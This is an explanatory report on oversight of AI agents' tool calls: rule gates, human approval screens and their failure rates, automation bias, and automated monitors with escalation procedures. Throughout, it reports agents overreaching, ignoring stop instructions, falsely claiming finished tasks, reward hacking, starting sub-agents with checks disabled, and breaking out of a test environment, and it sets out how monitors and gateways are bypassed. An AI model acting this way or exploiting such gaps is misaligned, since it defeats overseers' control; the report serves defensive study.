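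NOMOS lowered task completion by up to 76 percentage points in AgentDojo's other settings. In the workplace-chat tasks, one extra repair to the rules cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. The agent in those tasks often has to act on a name or address that it finds by reading, and the rule can't distinguish this from following an attacker's instruction. Such a gate suits a refund desk, where the order and account are already on file, far better than an assistant that has to read messages and act on them.

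Checking every tool call need not add much delay. The NOMOS gate takes about three microseconds to make a decision. Runs took 74% longer when a language model read the conversation before each change than with the gate.

### Intent, side routes and the work of writing rules

The shop's policy still doesn't distinguish the honest customer from the thief. NOMOS had the same weakness in the banking tests. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for, which the policy permitted because the user had paid that recipient before. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks. Those payments totaled $41,250, nearly all of it from four $10,000 payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

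Better-built software doesn't solve this. *Agenra* (2026) checks calls with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs, but it acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. Supporters of gates reply that rules can limit damage without detecting intent. Seven of the nine banking attacks depended on paying someone the user had not named, and one rule about recipients covered all seven, however the attacker worded the request. That is a good answer for payments, where the shop can specify normal amounts and recipients in advance. For calls that the rules can't clearly allow or block, the policy can require a person's approval.

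The more serious objection is that some actions can bypass the check, which breaks the rule that it must always be invoked. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action. It compares eight designs, from no check to one in the operating system's kernel, the core program through which nearly all other software reaches files and networks. A basic gateway in front of remote tools reliably checks one of the 15 paths. Five paths bypass every design outside the kernel, even when those designs are combined.

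A kernel check could in principle cover 13 paths, but it detects a program opening a file or a connection, not issuing a refund of 4,800 euros. The one kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues ran missed eight of 15 test actions, including all seven tool calls. They tested only four of the paths and based the rest of their comparison on analysis of the designs.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A support agent with three tools and no way to run code has few ways around the gateway, while a coding agent has many. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools still switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that organisations should restrict or confine code execution in high-risk deployments.

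Writing the rules also takes work, and a language model can do only part of it. Yu and colleagues used a model to generate 79 candidate rules from the airline's policy. Automatic checks found structural defects in 29 of them, and ten rules remained after further filtering and the merging of duplicates. In the retail test, one candidate required customers to prove their identity before any action, including the lookups that establish identity, which would have blocked every conversation. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not function.

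One rule for a telecom company passed every structural check but was backwards. It banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the company should send them. Replaying old transcripts revealed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 such requests in successful runs.

The ten checked airline rules performed about as well as 16 written by hand, and producing them took 40 calls to a model on the researchers' own hardware. Omissions are harder to catch than defects. The compiler found candidate rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the retail policy's twelve, so someone who knows the business still has to compare the rules with the document. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a log-only mode first. The shop could do that for a month and count how many honest customers its refund rules would have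 delayed.

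## The case for human approval before execution, and how well it works

The shop's policy holds the 4,800-euro refund for human review because it is above 1,000 euros. If the refund reaches a supervisor on the support desk, the supervisor can call the customer on the phone number the shop had before the bank details changed, which neither the provider's classifier nor the policy did. An honest customer will confirm the new account in a minute, but a thief who has only the customer's password probably won't be the one who answers. Software could text the same number, but only if somebody had anticipated this case.

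### Why people want a person at the gate

That kind of improvised check is a large part of the case for human approval before execution. Supporters think a person knows things about the customer, the business and the day's circumstances that nobody has written into a rule.

In guidance quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, calls the moment before an automated output takes effect "the critical window" for a human to step in. Asking the agent to wait is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. An approval gate sits in the software that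 runs the tool call, so the agent can't get past it just by ignoring an instruction.

Supporters also want a person to be responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that people are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood the situation well enough. In its experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one. By that standard, a supervisor who sees only the word "refund" and an Approve button probably understands too little to be morally responsible, even if they are blamed later.

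The big agent platforms have separately adopted much the same pattern, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers two versions. In one, the user can only confirm the proposed action or reject it. In the other, control returns to a human operator, who can change the parameters or add context first. The second would suit the shop's supervisor, who might want to redirect the 4,800 euros to the customer's old account.

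### How a sound gate works

In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026), Holloran, a software developer, decides which actions need approval by how bad a mistake would be. Drafting an e-mail or reading data needs only a log entry. An e-mail reply to a customer can go out without approval, unless it has new recipients or is part of a bulk mailing. Actions that move money, delete something or send anything else outside the company's systems always wait for a person. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise cared about an action's scope and risk, and whether they could undo it.

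Holloran's scheme would hold every refund, while the shop's policy holds only those that are large or go to an account not on file. The shop's policy seems better for a busy desk that mostly refunds 20 euros at a time. If nearly everything an agent does falls in the top tier, Holloran advises taking away some of its tools instead of adding prompts.

The approver's screen needs to show the exact arguments of the call and facts from a source other than the agent. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence because the same model wrote both the explanation and the call. In *CURA* (2026), an agent that operated a desktop computer failed 71 runs, ended 64 of them by claiming that it had finished, and never declared a failure. An agent's explanation can also persuade a human approver as easily as an automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer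 for the company's coding agent that doesn't receive the agent's prose, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the approval screen should quote the user's original instruction and state what the pending action and the earlier steps would do together. The approver should be able to open the evidence behind that statement, and the screen should show where evidence is missing.

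Some commands have effects that nobody can judge from their text. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs each proposed command in a copy of the workspace and records what it does. Approvers that relied on text blocked both dangerous commands and harmless ones with the same wording. Using the recorded effects reduced both wrong approvals and wrong blocks, and the system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless commands that shared their wording with dangerous ones.

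An approval should cover only the exact call shown to the supervisor. The gate can store the order, amount and account with the approval and check them against the call just before execution. If the agent has changed the account in between, the approval is void and the supervisor gets a new request. The approval should also work only once. Holloran warns that a double-click, or a retry after a crash, can replay it, so the payment code should refuse to act twice on the same call. It should also check that the approver has permission to perform the action personally. Otherwise, a junior employee could approve a refund they aren't allowed to issue themselves.

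A request may sit in a queue for hours, and circumstances can change in that time, so the gate has to repeat its checks when the answer arrives. Doing so would have caught the out-of-date insurance approval that Bhadane and colleagues describe. If nobody answers before the deadline, the gate should block the action. Claude Code's automatic mode ends the run if it needs to ask a person and no one is there. Hossain and colleagues treat missing evidence similarly. If their monitor can't trace where a file's contents came from, it returns "unknown" and the gate blocks the action. When a person refuses a request and gives a short reason, the agent can explain the delay to the customer instead of trying the same call again.

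### Two screens for one refund

A poor approval screen for the 4,800 euros could look like this:

```
The support agent wants to process a customer's refund.
Reason: the item arrived damaged and the customer has
asked for the money back.

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

A good one would use the shop's own records:

```
REFUND            4,800.00 of 4,800.00 euros paid
TO                account ending 7731
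ACCOUNT HISTORY   replaced account ending 0942 six days ago,
                  online, from a device new to this customer
REQUEST           "Please pay it to my new account."  [open message]
EARLIER REFUNDS   none on this order, none to this account
NOT KNOWN         whether the customer made the account change
HELD BECAUSE      amount is above 1,000 euros
EXPIRES           today at 17:00, then refused

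[Call the old number]  [Pay the old account]  [Reject]  [Approve]
```

The first screen may be entirely accurate and still give the supervisor nothing to check. Holloran uses the example "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", a mismatch that a reviewer would spot immediately. The thief's refund has no mismatch because the amount is right. A supervisor who glances only at the numbers would approve it on either screen, so the account history has to be prominent. The "not known" line also matters because it gives the supervisor a reason to make a phone call.

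### How often people catch a dangerous request

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35.0% of those that reached beyond the task, for example to read stored credentials.

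Players did worst on a command with a familiar name that runs whatever the project's files contain. They approved it 64.7% of the time, although the suspicious contents were in the history log just above the prompt. They also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

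The game probably overstates how well people spot threats at work, despite the time pressure. About a third of its commands were threats, and the goal was to find them. At work, threats are rare, and the person approving commands is trying to get something else done.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger wasn't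 especially hard to detect.

Anthropic published this result while making automated review the default, so it had a commercial reason to favor the finding. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, where they had little to lose. A developer protecting a live customer database would presumably do better than 13.6%, but the experiment can't show how much better.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier engineering article put the figure at 93%. Such rates alone are weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often cite them as proof. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer that replaced the user refused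 seven of those requests. If its decisions were about right, a perfectly attentive person would have approved 99% of the requests.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that they object when they have something worth reading, though a rejection is often just a request for a different approach.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was on in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

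### What a better screen changes

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens and 12 requests to decide on. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one of these, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

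| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and full history added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing exact arguments, which many developers would consider good practice, still left people approving 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from rearranging it is less certain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven out of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

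The best screen also depends on software finding the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor behind the screen detected 89.2% of the violations. For the other 10.8%, a real approver would have received no useful statement of what was wrong.

Yan's experiment had more encouraging results. In a simulated day, an assistant attempted 18 actions for people with no software background, and seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. They read plain descriptions of everyday actions, which probably helped. Only 20.6% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, participants blocked the overreaching actions about 68% of the time.

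Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions at a prompt. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on everything. The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts for it. Participants in every group said they felt highly in control, including the group that let the most excessive actions through.

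### Habit and automation bias

Fatigue from repeated prompts explains only some of these failures. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews a longer line of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. People, including experts, make errors of omission, where they do nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its advice despite evidence against it. The bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify what the system does. In one field study it cites, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

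People behave similarly when they review the work of coding agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing an agent. They tested the code and looked over the results, which would have resembled diligent review in a log of their clicks, but they did not gather the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

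Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if awareness made people careful. A possible explanation is that heavy users hear about more incidents.

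Scrutiny also declines over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of code changes submitted by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of changes from Devin, another agent. The effort reviewers put into their comments suggested habit more than well-earned trust, though better agents could explain some of the rise.

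Human review can fail even when an automated monitor has already found the problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models practise and earn rewards, had flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person had to rule on each one. By spring, flaws were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

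Anthropic doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing them. The reviewers overruled a system that was right, which is the reverse of automation bias. Green describes how people discount accurate advice as well as follow bad advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

### Ben Green's objection

Green argues that results like these undermine rules that let governments use algorithms as long as a person has some part in the decision. He surveyed 41 such policies, most of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, which an agency can get around by giving a person a token role. Others rely on officials' discretion, but officials often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, and none defines it precisely. These seven usually include the power to override the algorithm,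 an explanation of its output, and a warning not to rely on it too much. In the studies Green reviews, these measures either failed to improve decisions or proved very hard to achieve.

His second point is that such a policy lets a court approve a tool without deciding whether it is good enough to use at all. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy, so it required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use a score that changes no decisions, and if the score does change them, its errors matter and the judge's discretion is unlikely to fix them.

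Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. Even perfect oversight would not satisfy him in every case, because it would make an unjust system easier to defend.

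This is a serious challenge to the refund desk. The shop lets an agent propose payments based on messages from strangers, and considers this safe because a supervisor approves the large ones. If the supervisor catches only one bad refund in seven, the approval has mainly made a risky design look safe. A stricter rule that refunds go only to the account that paid would stop the thief without needing anyone's approval. The few honest customers who had closed their old accounts would need another way to get their refunds.

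However, Green's evidence applies to some approvals more than others. Most of it concerns predictions that a judge can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will offend again. The supervisor, by contrast, can look up when the account changed and ring the customer. Deciding whether a long program is safe to run is more like the judge's problem.

### Fewer prompts, more time and the right to refuse

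One common reply to Green is to ask people less often. The Singapore Consensus notes that Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show why this could help. The simulated reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

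where *C* is the number of requests a person can handle before attention starts to slip. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th request, 60% reliable at the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, the best policy sent 64% of them to this reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything let 57% through.

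Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. That curve also optimistically starts at 100%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh. If people start that low, reducing the number of prompts can't help much by itself. In Yan's study, the groups that received fewer prompts blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, although a day of 18 actions was probably too short to tire anyone. Cutting prompts probably helps most when approvers use the saved time to review each remaining request for longer.

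Reviewers' time limits how many actions they can approve. With the best screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, the median time was about 33 seconds per approval. At that rate, 200 approvals take just under two hours. If each one needs a five-minute phone call, they take almost 17 hours. DLA Piper, a law firm, warns of workflows in which a person is "in the loop" according to a governance document but has little time for the task. The shop could have time to call about every refund to a recently changed account, but not about every refund.

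Regulators also stress authority. Another law firm, Fox Rothschild (2025), summarises EDPS advice that operators should be able to override a system without fear of repercussions. Spain's data protection agency, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, wants the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight in Article 14, also requires those who oversee high-risk systems to have competence, training and authority. The supervisor's authority may depend in practice on whether the manager complains when a refund goes out a day late.

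Green accepts that some changes to the task itself could help. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before they saw its suggestion. The shop could hide the agent's recommendation until the supervisor had looked at the account history and identified who asked for the change.

### When approval protects and when it adds only a signature

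*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The supervisor can change the outcome only if the payment system waits for their answer. Their knowledge of the situation depends on the screen and the phone number, and long queues and tiredness weaken their control over their own actions. On intention, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the overseer should not benefit from approving the output. A bonus for closing cases quickly, for example, gives a supervisor a reason to click "yes".

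A shop can meet all four conditions on paper and still have a supervisor who misses most thefts, so it has to measure how many the supervisor catches. Anthropic's experiment offers a safe method, which is to occasionally change the text of a request to something the approver should refuse and ensure that it can never run. Even 20 such tests, spread over a few months, would easily distinguish a supervisor who catches nine in ten from one who catches one in seven. The planted refunds should resemble the thief's, with a normal amount and a suspicious account, because obvious fakes would inflate the supervisor's score. The shop should also include honest refunds from customers who have switched banks, or it might reward a supervisor for refusing everyone.

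Approval is most likely to add protection where requests are few, damage is hard to undo, and the approver can check a decisive fact without relying on the agent. The supervisor's phone call meets these conditions, and review by someone who knows a project well may too, as when an open-source maintainer rejected an agent's malicious change in 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, despite its testers' results.

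When a reviewer reaches the fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon, sees only a one-line command and has a colleague waiting for the result, the approval will mostly record who gave it and provide little real checking. Suppose a shop tests its supervisor by planting 20 bad refund requests among those an AI agent submits for approval, and the supervisor catches only three. A second approver looking at the same screen would probably miss many of the same ones. The shop would do better to stop the agent from paying new accounts until a test shows that someone can catch the bad requests.

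## The case for automated review that alerts people

A shop that issues a handful of large refunds a day can have a supervisor check each one, but a company whose agents make a million tool calls a day can't have a person check every call. At about 33 seconds per call, the pace Hossain and colleagues measured with their best screen, people would need around 9,200 hours to review one day's calls, or more than 1,100 eight-hour shifts, and the agents would spend most of their time waiting for review.

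Supporters of automated review would have another model examine the actions and alert a person only to the exceptions. That model only has to be better than the review that would otherwise take place. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the company's paid testers approved most of them. Anthropic also says the reviewer did no worse late in a session, unlike the testers.

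Some automated reviewers check an action before it happens and can block it. Others read transcripts afterwards, which is too late to stop an action such as a refund but allows a longer review that considers the whole run at once.

### Review before the action runs

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier text. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

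The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose. It also withholds tool results, because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions, so the classifier sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. A reviewer like this at the shop would receive the customer's message and the proposed refund, but not the lookup showing that the bank account changed six days ago. The shop would have to supply that fact from its own records. Anthropic has since given its classifier facts of this kind, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination.

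In a sample of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of misses, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 17% represents only nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

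In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified something the user said as consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that has blocked a command once is likely to block a close copy. Even so, an agent that keeps trying deserves a person's attention, whether or not the classifier blocks its latest attempt.

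OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature with a narrower trigger. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated workspace with limited file and network access, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. The reviewer reads a compact transcript and approves or refuses each request. Of the 10,000 actions in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven requests, after which Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

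Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on actions it should refuse. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of an overeager agent and 99.3% of synthetic attacks that planted instructions in what the agent read. The second figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. It falls to 90.2% when they are included, though the researchers thought most of the extra misses were not serious. On a harder benchmark the reviewer scored 96.1%, but a refusal at any point in the run counted as a catch.

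The measure of false alarms is weaker. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves, but this is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate only if those users had read the requests before approving them.

Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with hidden instructions. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode succeeded, but this is weak evidence for auto mode because only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without a reviewer. The results for Codex, made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

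Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

The classifier Anthropic built for its test environments after the summer's incidents is stricter, because a single flag ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic asks outside testers to do much the same, using a monitor that covers the model's reasoning, actions and network activity and has a description of what the exercise allows. The announcement gives no error rates for the classifier. A false alarm loses one test run, which is a small enough loss to justify a hard stop, but ending a customer's six-hour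 coding session by mistake would be much harder to defend.

### Review after the action has run

OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the system has reviewed tens of millions of interactions for actions that depart from the user's intent or violate company policy. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its tool calls and can pass a case to human reviewers.

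GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about such systems and concludes that outsiders can't judge how well they work. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks and reports how often they raise a flag, but later filters may discard some of those flags before a person sees them. So neither company has published the most useful figure, the share of attacks that reach a human reviewer.

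Anthropic does publish how much it monitors. ai.rud.is gives these rates from the company's August risk report, which covers February to July 2026:

| Anthropic's internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
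| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 runs a week, which is few enough for researchers to read properly. The review is useful only if the filters keep the right runs. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

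Much could still go wrong in the cases covered by the table's lower rows, and the table does not cover all usage. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. By the end of August, the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

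A company can search stored transcripts again when it learns what to look for, which no live check allows. In a later investigation, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, which by then was more than half a year old.

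### From a flag to a stopped run

A monitor's flag is only useful if it starts a procedure. OpenAI published one in August 2026, a month after its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. In the first stage, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations, as Anthropic's linear probe does, at every token the model produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each step. They examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

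OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes of its system flagging the activity. For the most serious cases, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule is the most valuable because it decides what happens when nobody is sure. Stopping a large training run is expensive, and without such a rule the need to investigate becomes a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI discloses in its technical report on the July incident that in June, before the rule existed, on-call staff investigated an alert about a test run and advised that stopping it was not required.

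The procedure is still slow compared with an agent. The two periods add up to an hour, and the first starts when the system flags the activity, not when the agent acts. An agent that makes a call every ten seconds would make another 360 in that hour. An hour may be enough to interrupt a break-in that takes days, but a refund or a database deletion has to be blocked before it happens.

The pause also depends on somebody answering the page, so a test can keep running if nobody does. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period.

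OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, the requirement covers all use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it now monitors.

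### Ten harmful calls in a million

When harmful actions are rare, most alerts are false, as with the weapons classifier. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and ten of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest:

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ true alerts}$$

$$999{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 4{,}000 \text{ false alerts}$$

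Only one alert in about 445 is real. At three minutes each, the alerts take 200 hours to review, which is a day's work for 25 people. Nearly all of that time would go to dismissing false alarms. Anthropic's testers showed that this kind of repetition makes people less attentive, so the reviewers would probably dismiss some of the nine true alerts too.

Now suppose a second, stronger monitor reviews the flagged calls and keeps 95% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones.

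| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Time to review at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 10 | 999,990 | 50,000 hours |
| After the first monitor | 9 | 4,000 | 200 hours |
| After the second monitor | 8.55 | 40 | 2.4 hours |

One person can now review all the alerts in a morning, and more than one in six is real. The company also misses one more harmful call about every two days. The reduction in work is well worth the extra misses, which is why both laboratories use several stages.

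If the company measured the second monitor's 95% and 1% rates on ordinary traffic, the table holds only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because models tend to flag the same harmless calls. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false alarms, 400 would remain, and the review would take about 20 hours.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode allow a rough check, since its second stage worked only on what the first had flagged. The second stage kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the true ones. At those rates, the company in the example would get about 190 false alerts and eight true ones a day, which would take ten hours to review. That is four times the work in the table, but a small team could do it.

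The example also assumes that the company monitors every call. If it monitored a random 0.2% of them, as Anthropic did with some of its traffic, the sample would include one of the ten daily harmful calls about once every 50 days. The chance of detection is higher if an agent does harm over a long series of calls, because the monitor has to catch only one of them.

### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistakes

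A company usually picks a reviewer from the same family of models as the agent. OpenAI, for example, describes Codex's reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job. If one model interprets "clean up old branches" as permission to delete a colleague's work, another from the same family may interpret it the same way.

Trębacz and colleagues answer that the main agent and the reviewer have different incentives. The main agent has to finish the job, so it is under pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This is a good argument for separating the roles. But separating them doesn't help when both models misread an instruction, and Anthropic's account of its misses suggests that such misreadings are a large part of the problem.

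BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of auto mode in which researchers gave Claude Code 128 variations on four routine maintenance tasks, many of them vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far, or 81%. Going by the published totals, 51 of those 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action from review. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, and the tests used an older agent, so the 81% is not a rate for everyday use. The result still suggests that auto mode is much weaker when the user's instructions are vague, which is also when an agent is most likely to overreach.

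People don't reliably catch the dangerous commands that automated review misses. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. They caught almost 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, so a company can't estimate its risk by multiplying the two miss rates.

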